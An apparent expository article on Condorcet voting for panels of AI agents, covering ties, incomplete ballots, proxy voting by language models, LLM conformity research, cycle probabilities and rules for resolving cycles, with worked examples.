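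To resolve each inconsistent group, Yu and colleagues rank its answers by how many comparisons they win or tie, and treat equal totals as ties. In a simple three-way cycle, every answer has one win, so all three tie. They used these rankings to remove about a fifth of the comparisons from a training set. A smaller model trained on the remaining data had a non-transitivity rate of 50.50%, compared with 64.28% for one trained on the full set, but its agreement with human graders was only 0.6% higher.

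A panel using a Condorcet rule may not need to resolve an agent's cycle. The count uses only each agent's choice in each pair, so an agent with a cycle can add one vote for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A. IRV couldn't use this ballot because the ballot has no first choice. Theorems about ranked voting may not apply when such ballots are included, because they assume that every ballot is a ranking.

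### Ties and missing options

If an agent ranks two options equally, the program can count it for neither when comparing them. X then beats Y if more agents prefer X to Y than Y to X, even if neither group is a majority of the panel. Equal rankings also allow two options to tie even when the number of agents is odd. For example, if one agent on a panel of nine is indifferent, the other eight can split four to four.

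Forbidding ties makes ballots tidier, but it can turn indifference into an arbitrary preference. Chawla and colleagues note that language models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases, or answer that they are picking at random, so their statistical model includes a probability that an answer is random. Developers can keep these random answers out of the count by allowing ties.

Incomplete rankings are harder to handle because an option may be missing for different reasons. An agent asked to rank only its favourites implies that it prefers them to everything else, so the usual treatment is to place the unranked options below the ranked ones, tied with one another. But if the agent overlooked an option, or its reply was cut short, the ballot contains no information about that option, and the program should leave it out of that agent's comparisons.

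Incomplete rankings can change the winner. In the main example, B is the Condorcet winner and beats C by six to three. Four of B's six votes come from the agents who rank A > B > C. If those four agents name only A, they no longer count in the comparison between B and C, and C wins it by three to two. A still loses to both B and C by five to four, so C becomes the Condorcet winner, although no agent has changed its mind.

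It therefore makes sense to ask again for the missing part of a ranking before counting. If some agents still don't answer, the developer should report how many expressed a preference in each pair. A result of one to zero has the same margin as five to four, but it reflects only one agent's view.

### Voting for someone who is absent

An agent voting on a person's behalf can produce a complete and stable ballot that doesn't match what the person wants. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI Voting*, tested for this mismatch by giving GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B descriptions of real voters and comparing the models' ballots with the voters' own. The elections included American presidential contests and a vote on local projects in Aarau, Switzerland. The version published in *EPJ Data Science* (2026) covers 363 elections, up from 306 in the earlier draft.

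The researchers measured how often the two ballots agreed in head-to-head comparisons. In the American elections, where each voter chose between two candidates, agreement averaged 82.3%, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the Aarau projects it was only 27.15% in a survey before the vote and 5.2% in the vote itself. The models' votes also depended more on the ballot format than humans' votes did. Agreement between the same voter's ballots in different formats was 97.1% for humans, 72.1% for GPT-3.5 and 78.3% for Llama3-8B. Llama3-8B's lead over GPT-3.5 means less than it appears to, because the model kept choosing from a small set of projects.

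These models are old, and none of the ballots was a full ranking, so we can't tell from the percentages how well a current assistant would rank three meeting times. The finding that information about the voter matters is more likely to hold for current assistants. Leaving out a voter's preferences about projects reduced agreement by 18.1%, the largest drop for any type of information, while leaving out political interest reduced it by 3.5%.

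In the Zurich experiment, Yang and colleagues gave each model a persona, a short description of one student's stated interests and priorities. On ballots that approved five projects, this raised the average overlap between GPT-4's choices and the student's from 0.18 to 0.30, where 1 means identical choices. But GPT-4 followed the descriptions too closely, favouring projects in the students' own districts and preferred categories more than the students themselves did. An assistant told that its owner likes trains could make the same mistake by ranking every rail project above a park the owner would choose.

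Errors on individual ballots can partly cancel out in the group's decision. In the Aarau data, Majumdar and colleagues found that the results of human and AI voting agreed much more than individual human and AI ballots did, especially under rules that choose a set of projects to represent different groups of voters. One such rule, equal shares, gives each voter control over an equal part of the budget. When voters with little political engagement did not vote, adding AI ballots for up to three quarters of them restored up to 50% more of the lost agreement than adding AI ballots for voters absent at random.

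That is encouraging for a city choosing many projects, but a Condorcet rule elects one option, and a few wrong ballots can reverse a close comparison. It also doesn't help a person whose assistant voted for something they didn't want. People can check for this before the vote by privately ranking a few options and comparing their ranking with the assistant's.

### Why agents should vote without seeing other ballots

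A language model may change its answer when it sees what others have chosen. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou asked six recent models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude and Gemini, to fill a blank in each of ten sentences. They then asked each model to choose between two words, first alone and then after telling it that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. When the model had sometimes written both words unprompted, telling it about one other participant raised how often it chose the less common word by an average of 22 percentage points. Telling it about ten participants raised this by 49 points, and telling it about five had almost as large an effect. With ten participants, the average shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

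The models almost never moved towards a word with a very different meaning. This is only partly reassuring for a panel, because agents are most easily influenced when they find two options similarly good, and those votes often settle close comparisons. If an agent voting alone would choose Y over X 30% of the time, a shift of 22 points after seeing one other vote would raise that to 52%, making Y its more likely choice.

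Agents can also adopt other agents' answers when those answers are clearly wrong. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models seven identical wrong answers to questions from nine sets of tasks. The models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when asked to reason first. When the researchers assigned models to a meaningless "blue" group, conformity was 16.4% if the others were blue and 4.2% if they were green. If agents must see each other's answers, removing names and group labels would at least prevent the effect of group labels.

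A panel cannot rely on a dissenter to prevent conformity. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) found that even a small share of correct answers greatly reduced conformity in a simple visual task. But in the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, one correct answer from the majority's own group made almost no difference. Bellina and colleagues also found that most models conformed more when told that others would see their answer. Agents should therefore not see other ballots before voting, and their instructions should say that their ballots will stay private until everyone has voted.

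If agents can keep revising their votes, conformity can produce agreement that has little to do with their preferences. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied whether groups of agents can reach consensus without outside direction in *Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale*. According to AlphaGalileo's press release about the paper, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, agents chose repeatedly between two equally good options while seeing what the others chose. Groups of about 30 could agree using the simplest of ten models, and groups of up to about 1,000 could agree using the best. Such conformity is useful if any shared choice will do, but it can override real preferences.

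De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, examined groups whose members did lean one way. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, updating one agent at a time after showing it everyone else's current position. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion closely followed this formula:

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

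Here *m* is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and *h* is the agent's own leaning. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If β is 2, *h* is 0.1 and the group is evenly split, an agent chooses the first opinion about 60% of the time. But if 45 of 50 agents support the second, this falls to about 6%, so the group can remain with the second opinion even though its members lean towards the first. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs had values of β and *h* that made this possible.

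Counting votes doesn't undo such influence. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026), a majority of six models wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless items when each judged alone, but 100% after all six had read the same message endorsing the wrong verdict. Voting separately doesn't remove errors the models already share, but it avoids adding new ones of this kind and makes it harder for an agent to tailor a false ballot to the votes of others.

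Agents that vote privately may miss something useful that another agent knows. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent read five others' answers and reasons before deciding. When all five were trying to answer correctly, its accuracy generally stayed the same or rose slightly. Most models also withstood one or two agents arguing for a wrong answer, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three.

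A panel can keep some of this benefit by letting agents share evidence, such as a sensor reading or a price, before they vote, without revealing their rankings. If the agents need a full discussion, the developer can collect private ballots before and after it. If the winner changes, someone can then check whether new evidence or only other agents' opinions caused the change. This check is still needed when agents agree quickly. In tests with *MALLM*, the discussion framework, agents that could see every message agreed after 1.75 turns on average, compared with 2.61 for agents that saw only the previous message, but they were no more accurate.

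## How often majority cycles occur

Even when every agent submits a complete and sincere ranking, the panel's majorities can contradict one another. Suppose nine agents rank three plans like this:

| Number of agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > B > C |
| 3 | B > C > A |
| 2 | C > A > B |

A beats B by six to three, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by five to four. Whichever plan the panel adopts, a majority prefers another.

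Every agent here has a consistent ranking, but each majority is a different group of agents. The agents that rank A > B > C or C > A > B form the majority for A over B, while those that rank A > B > C or B > C > A form the majority for B over C. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, but only four of the nine agents hold both preferences, which is short of a majority.

In a cycle of three options, at least one majority is no larger than two thirds of the panel. An agent with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so nine agents supply at most 18 votes for them, an average of six per majority. In this example, the smallest majority depends on a single agent. If one of the three agents who rank B > C > A switched to B > A > C, A would beat C by five to four and become the Condorcet winner.

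### Random rankings

Estimates of how often majority cycles occur usually start by assuming impartial culture, under which all profiles are equally likely. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so three agents can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles.

For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, each result needs at least two votes, or six in all. No agent can supply more than two, so every agent must supply exactly two. Only the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B do this. If two agents submitted the same ranking, it would decide every comparison and there would be no cycle, so the agents must submit one of each. They can do this in six ways, and another six profiles produce the opposite cycle. The probability of a cycle is therefore 12/216, or 1/18 (about 5.6%).

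For larger panels, Kim and Shin (2026), in *Kelly's Conjectures on Condorcet Winner Probabilities for Odd Electorates*, use a formula that covers any odd number of agents *n* and any number of options *m*. Imagine that each agent gives every option a random score between 0 and 1 and ranks the options by score. If option A's scores are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, a rival scores lower than A on ballot *i* with probability *u*ᵢ. Let *W*(*u*) be the probability that A beats that rival on a majority of ballots. Once we know A's scores, its comparisons with different rivals are independent, so A beats all of them with probability *W*(*u*)^(*m*−1). Averaging over A's possible scores, and multiplying by *m* because any option could be the winner, gives

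P(Condorcet winner) = *m* ∫ *W*(*u*)^(*m*−1) d*u*

For three agents and three options this equals 17/18, which matches the count above. For nine agents and three options it is about 92.2%, so about 7.8% of profiles have a cycle. Kim and Shin prove that, on odd panels of at least three agents, adding an option always makes a Condorcet winner less likely, as does adding two agents when there are at least three options.

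The effect of adding agents soon levels off. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, give the limit for three options and a very large panel, which Guilbaud first published:

3/4 + (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.912

The chance of a cycle therefore approaches about 8.8%. The 1/3 in the formula is the correlation between two comparisons that share an option. Three of the six rankings put A above B, and two of those three also put A above C, so beating B makes A more likely to beat C. Adding options raises the chance of a cycle much more than adding agents does. With a very large panel, the chance of no Condorcet winner is about 18% for four options, 25% for five and 37% for seven.

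These figures assume an odd number of agents or a panel so large that ties are very rare. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, found that panels with an even number of voters have a Condorcet winner noticeably less often. Under impartial culture, any two options tie about 25% of the time with ten agents, so ten agents choosing among three options have a Condorcet winner only 58% of the time, compared with 92% for nine agents. Most of that difference comes from ties, which a developer can avoid by using an odd panel and asking for strict rankings.

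### Small panels with many options

Unlike most elections, a panel of AI agents may have few voters and many options, such as three agents choosing among 100 candidate designs. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found that under impartial culture, the chance of a Condorcet winner with three agents and *m* options is approximately 2.78/√*m* when *m* is large. This gives about 28% for 100 options and 14% for 400. The approximation doesn't work for short ballots, since it exceeds 100% for seven options, where the true figure is about 76%.

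A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose an option is in the top fraction *x* of all three ballots. A random rival ranks above it on any one ballot with probability about *x*, and on at least two ballots with probability about 3*x*². The option has a good chance of beating all *m* rivals only if *mx*² is around one or less, so *x* can't be much more than 1/√*m*. The probability that a given option ranks that high on all three ballots is about (1/√*m*)³. Since there are *m* options, the probability that one of them beats all the others is roughly *m* × (1/√*m*)³ = 1/√*m*.

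Larger panels are less likely to have a Condorcet winner, because an option has to be near the top of more ballots. Sauermann proved that for 2*k* − 1 agents and *m* options, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls in proportion to *m*^(−(*k*−1)/*k*). For nine agents, *k* is 5 and the exponent is −0.8, so doubling a long list of options cuts the chance by about 43%.

The chance of a Condorcet winner can fall at Sauermann's rate, apart from logarithmic factors, even when some options are better than others. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* for the Luce model, which gives each option a positive strength. An agent picks its first choice with probability proportional to strength, then its second from the remaining options in the same way, and so on. The result holds as long as the strengths stay between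 two fixed limits.

This holds even if one option is much stronger than the rest. If one option has a strength of 10 and 999 others each have a strength of 1, an agent would rank the strongest first only about 1% of the time, because there are so many weaker options. On a panel of nine, the chance of a Condorcet winner still tends to zero if up to three agents rank the options in some other way, provided their rankings are independent of the other six agents'.

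The result depends on these limits, and the theorem wouldn't apply if the best option's strength grew with the length of the list. Sauermann makes a similar point about friends choosing a holiday rental, who usually agree because some rentals are plainly better than others. A developer with hundreds of candidate designs could therefore filter out the bad ones before the vote, which shortens the ballot and saves the agents from ranking options nobody wants.

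### Cycles that don't affect the winner

A profile can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner. If all nine agents in the cycle example ranked a fourth plan, D, first, D would beat A, B and C, which would still form a cycle. A panel that needs only one plan could ignore the cycle, but the cycle would matter if the panel also needed an agreed second choice in case D failed.

If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. Every option loses to some other option, so from any starting option we can move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on without end. Because the list of options is finite, this path must eventually return to an option it has already visited.

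As the number of options grows, the chance of some cycle rises much faster than the chance of having no Condorcet winner. Suppose three agents rank 100 options at random. We can divide 99 of the options into 33 separate groups of three, each of which forms a cycle with probability 1/18. The chance that no group forms a cycle is (17/18)³³, or about 15%, so at least about 85% of these profiles contain a cycle. The real figure is higher because there are 161,700 possible groups of three. About one in four of these profiles would still have a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues proved that the chance of having no cycle falls exponentially with the number of options, both under impartial culture and in the Luce model with limited strengths.

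Reports of frequent cycles can make Condorcet voting look much less workable than it is if they count every profile that contains a cycle. A cycle leaves the panel without a clear winner only when it is in the Smith set, the smallest group of options that each beat every option outside the group.

### Panels that lean towards one ranking

Impartial culture assumes that agents have nothing in common. In 1967 Williamson and Sargent proposed a small change, now known as perturbed culture: each voter adopts the same particular ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, explains that for any θ above zero, the probability that there is no Condorcet winner tends to zero as the number of voters grows. Durand adds that this prediction fits real data better than impartial culture's, though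 neither model is meant to be realistic.

It can take many voters for a shared leaning to make cycles unlikely. If θ is 0.1, each voter prefers the favoured ranking's top option to any given rival with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The top option then wins that comparison about 99.9% of the time with 1,001 voters, but only 62% of the time with nine agents. A slight shared leaning therefore does little to prevent cycles in a small panel.

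Panels looking for a correct answer often have a stronger leaning. Caizergues and colleagues use the Mallows model, in which each swap of neighbouring options that separates a ballot from the true ranking makes that ballot less likely. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the truly best option is the Condorcet winner tends to one. In one of their simulations with three options, each swap made a ballot half as likely. With 30 or more voters, the truly worst option was never the Condorcet winner in 10,000 simulated profiles.

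The agents' rankings can be wrong even when no cycle occurs, because copies of one language model that share a mistake would produce few cycles.

These results don't contradict Sauermann's, because they concern a different limit. Both Durand and Caizergues et al. fix the number of options and let the number of voters grow, while Sauermann fixes the number of voters and lets the number of options grow. A developer with nine agents and three plans is far from both limits, so the figures for small panels are more useful.

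### Elections and online polls

Cycles are rare in public elections. *BallotRank* finds a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 ranked elections in the United States, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections it examines.

The two American exceptions were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with roughly 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of the voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had reversed that order, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, the smallest margin in the cycle was 46 votes.

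Votes with fewer voters and more options are a better guide to what panels of agents might face. *BallotRank* also covers 22,309 polls from an online voting service, of which only 73.6% had a Condorcet winner. Those with a winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Some of the other 26.4% must be ties, so the cycle rate is lower than that. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, separately checked about 10,000 of its polls and found cycles in 17% of those with at least ten votes, but only 2.1% of those with at least 100.

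Simulations also show that a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as options are added. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites work by Brandt and Seedig on 15 voters in a spatial model, where each voter prefers the closest options. The chance of a Condorcet winner was 98% with three options and 59% with 50.

The type of voter also matters. In Boehmer and Schaar's collection of real rankings, 86% of elections had a Condorcet winner, but only 37% did when the "voters" were indicators for judging cities. A Condorcet winner had to beat every rival outright, so ties may explain some of the elections without one. Still, the gap suggests that the criteria for judging cities conflict more than the rankings in most of the other data do.

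### Agents that judge by different criteria

Sauermann proved that a Condorcet winner is least likely when every ballot is a rotation of the same list, not under impartial culture, as some earlier writers thought. With three options, each agent picks A > B > C, B > C > A or C > A > B with equal probability. Three agents then produce a cycle 22% of the time, compared with 5.6% under impartial culture, and nine agents produce one 57% of the time. In both cases, a cycle occurs whenever no ranking has a majority. The nine-agent cycle example is a profile of this kind, with the rankings split four, three and two.

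Rotations like these can arise when each agent judges by a different criterion. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found an example in test results for language models. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, for which an evaluation project called HELM had recorded several metrics. They treated the metrics as voters and the language models as options. In formal logic, three metrics ranked three older models as follows:

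| Metric | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 > Qwen1.5 > GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 > GPT-3.5 > GPT-4 |
| Shortness of answer | GPT-3.5 > GPT-4 > Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and shortness, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and shortness, so majority voting across the three metrics produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

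That number is less alarming than it sounds because it comes from a search for any cycle among 23 language models, which form 1,771 groups of three. If three metrics ranked the models at random, about 98 of those groups would form a cycle, so it is not surprising that most subjects have at least one. The number also doesn't measure how often there was no Condorcet winner.

No agents voted in this study, so 51 out of 57 is not an estimate of how often panels of agents will disagree in this way. The study does show that cycles can arise from ordinary trade-offs between accuracy, speed and length, without false ballots or faulty reasoning. If a developer tells each agent to judge by a single criterion, the agents' rankings will be much like those based on these metrics. Asking every agent to weigh all the criteria would probably make their rankings more alike and cycles less common.

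### Options along a line

Some kinds of disagreement can't produce a cycle. Suppose the nine vehicles in a platoon are choosing a speed of 70, 80 or 90 km/h. Each ranks speeds lower the further they are from its favourite in either direction, so their preferences are called single-peaked. The vehicles can disagree about which speed is best, but none will rank 80 last, since it lies between the other two.

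With an odd number of agents, single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner. If the nine vehicles are ordered from lowest to highest favourite speed, the fifth vehicle's favourite beats every other speed. The fifth vehicle and the four before it prefer that speed to any higher one, which gives it at least five of the nine votes. Likewise, the fifth vehicle and the four after it prefer it to any lower speed. The same argument works for any number of options on the line.

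The earlier example, in which B was the Condorcet winner with only two first places, has this structure. Its ballots were A > B > C, C > B > A and B > C > A, so B was never last and the plans fit on a line with B in the middle. In the cycle example, each plan is last on at least two ballots, so the plans don't fit on a line in any order. With three options, a program can test for single-peaked preferences by checking whether some option is never last.

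Single-peaked preferences are sufficient to prevent a cycle but not necessary. For example, if five of nine agents submit the same ranking, there can't be a cycle, however the other four vote. Many decisions involve more than one dimension. If the vehicles had to choose a speed and a following distance together, their preferences might no longer fit on a line, and cycles would be possible again.

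Gordienko and colleagues tested how often metrics' rankings of language models were single-peaked, using 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. The rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects for 1,426 combinations (41%). In one setting, three metrics' rankings were single-peaked for business ethics but not for abstract algebra.

### Who sets the order of the votes

Some panels vote on two options at a time, keep the winner and compare it with the next option. If there is a Condorcet winner and everyone votes sincerely, the order makes no difference, because that option wins as soon as it enters and keeps winning. In a cycle, the order decides the result. The nine agents in the cycle example could elect any of the three plans:

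| First vote | Second vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 6 to 3 | C beats A, 5 to 4 | C |
| B beats C, 7 to 2 | A beats B, 6 to 3 | A |
| C beats A, 5 to 4 | B beats C, 7 to 2 | B |

The plan that enters last wins every time, so whoever sets the order can choose the winner without changing any ballots. If a coordinating program instead puts plans to a vote as they arrive, the slowest agent's plan could win just because it came last.

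The agents might not notice the cycle, because they vote on only two of the three pairs. When A faces B first, C wins without facing B, even though seven of the nine agents prefer B to C.

A longer list of options gives the organiser, whether a person or a program, more choices. If no pairs tie, the organiser can get any member of the Smith set elected by choosing the right order. The options outside the set come first, followed by the members, arranged so that each member beats the one before it and the intended winner comes last. No order can elect an option outside the set, because the first member to enter takes the lead and only another member can beat it.

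Collecting complete rankings before counting takes away this power, because a program can compare every pair at once. The program will detect any cycle, but the panel needs to agree in advance on how to resolve one, because whoever chooses the method after seeing the ballots could still choose the winner.

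## Picking a winner when there is a cycle

When its majorities form a cycle, a panel still has to adopt something, and Condorcet rules differ in how they choose it. In the cycle example from the last section, four agents rank A > B > C, three rank B > C > A and two rank C > A > B. The three majorities are:

| Majority | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 7 to 2 | 5 |
| A over B | 6 to 3 | 3 |
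| C over A | 5 to 4 | 1 |

Copeland's rule gives an option one point for each rival it beats and half a point for each rival it ties with, and the option with the highest total wins. Here every plan has one win, so all three tie. This happens in every three-option cycle, so Copeland's rule can't pick a single winner even in the simplest kind of cycle. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, proposes that if several options tie for the most wins, the one with the smallest loss should be elected. Here that is A, which loses to C by one vote.

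### Setting aside the weakest majority

The other main rules use the size of each majority from the start. Holliday notes that many of them are equivalent when there are only three options and no head-to-head ties. In that case, they elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the option with the smallest loss. But they reach A by different steps, and with four or more options those steps can lead to different winners.

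**Minimax** elects the option whose largest loss is smallest. A's largest loss is 1, B's is 3 and C's is 5, so A wins.

**Ranked Pairs**, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, builds an order from the largest majorities down:

1. List the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Accept each one in turn, but skip it if it would complete a cycle with those already accepted.
3. Elect the option that no accepted majority puts below another.

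In the example, the rule accepts B over C and then A over B. These two already place A above C, so the rule skips C over A. The final order is A > B > C.

**Schulze's rule** compares chains of majorities, called paths. A path is as strong as its smallest margin. One option finishes ahead of another if its strongest path to the other is stronger than the strongest path back, and the winner is the option that no rival finishes ahead of. The path from A to C through B has margins of 3 and 5, so its strength is 3, and C's direct win over A has a strength of 1. A's direct win over B has a strength of 3, and the path from B back to A through C has a strength of 1. A therefore finishes ahead of both and wins.

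**Split Cycle** is a newer rule, proposed in *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020). It finds the majority with the smallest margin in each cycle, then discards all of those majorities together. Any option with no remaining loss wins. The example has one cycle, and discarding C's majority over A leaves A unbeaten.

**Kemeny's rule** compares every possible order of the options with the agents' ballots. For each order, it counts one disagreement every time an agent ranks a pair of options the other way. The winner is the top option in the order with the fewest disagreements. That order can also serve as the best estimate of a true order.

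| Order | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| A > B > C | 10 |
| B > C > A | 12 |
| B > A > C | 13 |
| C > A > B | 14 |
| A > C > B | 15 |
| C > B > A | 17 |

The 10 for A > B > C comes from three agents who prefer B to A, two who prefer C to B and five who prefer C to A.

The argument for A is that it comes closest to being a Condorcet winner. A would win both of its comparisons if one agent reversed its order of A and C. B would need two agents to reverse their order of A and B, and C would need three to reverse their order of B and C. Five of the nine agents prefer C to A, but larger majorities prefer A to B and B to C.

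Real cycles can be much more lopsided than this one. In *Stable Voting*, Holliday and Pacuit (2021) recounted the ballots from a 2007 Glasgow council election as if voters were filling one seat. Stephen Dornan beat John Flanagan by 602 votes, Flanagan beat Allison Hunter by 86, and Hunter beat Dornan by 21. Plurality and IRV would elect Hunter, but every rule that sets aside the weakest majority in this cycle, Hunter's over Dornan, would elect Dornan.

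These calculations measure a majority by its margin, but some versions of the rules use the number of votes on the winning side. With complete rankings and no ties, both measures put the majorities in the same order. They can differ when agents leave options tied or unranked. Holliday and Pacuit compare a 51–49 result with one where 50 voters prefer X to Y and the other 50 are indifferent. Counting votes on the winning side makes 51–49 the bigger win, even though nobody in the second case prefers Y to X. Margins seem the better choice here, though a panel with many missing rankings should also set a minimum number of votes for each pair.

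### Falling back on Borda or IRV

Several rules elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise switch to a different kind of count. Black's rule switches to the Borda count. In the example, A and B get 10 points each and C gets 7, so Black's rule needs a tie-break between A and B.

Nanson's rule removes every option whose Borda score is below average, recalculates the scores and repeats. The average here is 9, so the rule removes C, and A then beats B by six to three.

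Other hybrids switch to IRV. Some apply it to all the options, and others first remove everything outside the Smith set, which contains all three plans here. C has the fewest first places, so it is eliminated and its two ballots pass to A, which then beats B by six to three. The main advantage of these hybrids is that they resist strategic ballots, but they are harder to check from a summary of the vote because first places matter as well as margins. If a developer must keep individual ballots private and publishes only the table of pairwise results, anyone can recompute a Minimax winner, but not the winner under an IRV hybrid.

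### Drawing the winner at random

A maximal lottery assigns each option a probability and draws the winner. The probabilities come from a game. Two players each secretly name a plan, and the player whose plan wins head to head collects the margin from the other. If both name the same plan, nobody pays. One player's winnings are:

| Player's plan | Opponent names A | Opponent names B | Opponent names C |
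|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| B | −3 | 0 | +5 |
| C | +1 | −5 | 0 |

A player who always names the same plan will lose to an opponent who notices, as in rock-paper-scissors. A maximal lottery is a mixture that loses nothing on average, whatever the opponent names. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities of naming A, B and C. The average winnings are *c* − 3*b* against A, 3*a* − 5*c* against B and 5*b* − *a* against C, and none of these may be negative. So

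5*b* ≥ *a* ≥ (5/3)*c* ≥ 5*b*

The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all the quantities in it must be equal. That gives *a* = 5*b* and *c* = 3*b*. The probabilities must add up to one, so 9*b* = 1, and the lottery picks A with probability 5/9, B with 1/9 and C with 3/9.

In any three-option cycle, the lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. C therefore gets three times B's chance, even though C's loss is larger than B's. C has this advantage because it is the only plan that beats A, the plan the lottery picks most often.

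*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* explains that such a lottery always exists and that there is only one when the number of voters is odd. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of one, so the draw matters only when there isn't one. Even then, the draw is usually among few options. In simulations by Brandt and Seedig with up to 30 options, fewer than four on average had any chance of winning. The older method of picking one agent at random and adopting its first choice leaves far more to chance. In the main example, B was the Condorcet winner but had only two of the nine first places, so the older method would elect B only 22% of the time.

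A lottery is easiest to justify when agents with conflicting preferences face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the nine robots keep the same rankings for 45 crates. Minimax would send every crate to A, which three of the robots rank last. The lottery would send about 25 to A, 5 to B and 15 to C. If the robots know all 45 crates in advance, they could use the probabilities as shares and skip the random draw. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* suggests both uses, but says that lotteries would be highly controversial in a major political election.

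For a single important decision, a predictable rule is easier to defend than a lottery. The lottery has one chance in three of picking C, although seven of the nine agents prefer B to C, and good average performance does little to make up for one bad draw. The probabilities can also change a lot when the voters change. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses these lotteries to compare AI models, reports this sensitivity and proposes a version that guards against the worst plausible mix of voters. A lottery is even less useful when the panel is looking for a correct answer, because if the ballots make A the most likely answer, giving B and C a chance of being drawn makes the panel more likely to be wrong.

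*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same lottery for training language models on human preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues had shown that the standard method, which learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of answers, effectively applies a Borda count. If three of five people rank blue > red > green and two rank red > green > blue, red gets 7 points and blue gets 6, so training favours red even though a majority ranks blue first. A maximal lottery would pick blue. The paper proves that an existing family of training methods, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates a maximal lottery.

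### Four options and four possible winners

With four options the rules can part ways completely. Suppose 25 agents rank plans A, B, C and D:

| Number of agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | A > B > C > D |
| 2 | B > A > C > D |
| 9 | D > A > B > C |
| 6 | C > B > D > A |
| 2 | C > D > B > A |

| Majority | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| D over A | 17 to 8 | 9 |
| A over C | 17 to 8 | 9 |
| B over C | 17 to 8 | 9 |
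| C over D | 16 to 9 | 7 |
| A over B | 15 to 10 | 5 |
| B over D | 14 to 11 | 3 |

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so all four plans are in the Smith set.

| Rule | What decides it | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A and B have two wins each | A and B tie |
| Minimax | Largest losses: A 9, B 5, C 9, D 7 | B |
| Ranked Pairs | Skips C over D and B over D | D |
| Schulze | B's paths to A, C and D have strengths 7, 9 and 7, and every path back has strength 5 | B |
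| Split Cycle | Discards A over B, B over D and C over D | B and D tie |
| Kemeny | A > B > C > D has 63 disagreements, D > A > B > C has 64 | A |
| Black | Borda scores: A 40, B 41, C 32, D 37 | B |
| Nanson | C and D fall below the average of 37.5, then A beats B | A |
| IRV within the Smith set | B goes out, then A and C tie for last | C or D |
| Maximal lottery | A 3/17, B 9/17, C 0, D 5/17 | Random |

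Ranked Pairs and Schulze disagree because they treat the majority for C over D differently. Ranked Pairs first accepts the three margins of 9, which place D above A and A above C, so it skips C over D. It can then accept A over B without contradiction, which gives the order D > A > B > C. Schulze still counts C over D as a link in the path from B through C and D to A. That path has a strength of 7, which is stronger than A's direct win over B.

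B has the best claim to win in this example. No plan has more wins, and B's largest loss is smaller than any other plan's. Holliday's repair of Copeland's rule also elects B. D wins under Ranked Pairs because the rule disregards a 16–9 majority against it. Kemeny's choice of A depends on a single disagreement out of more than sixty.

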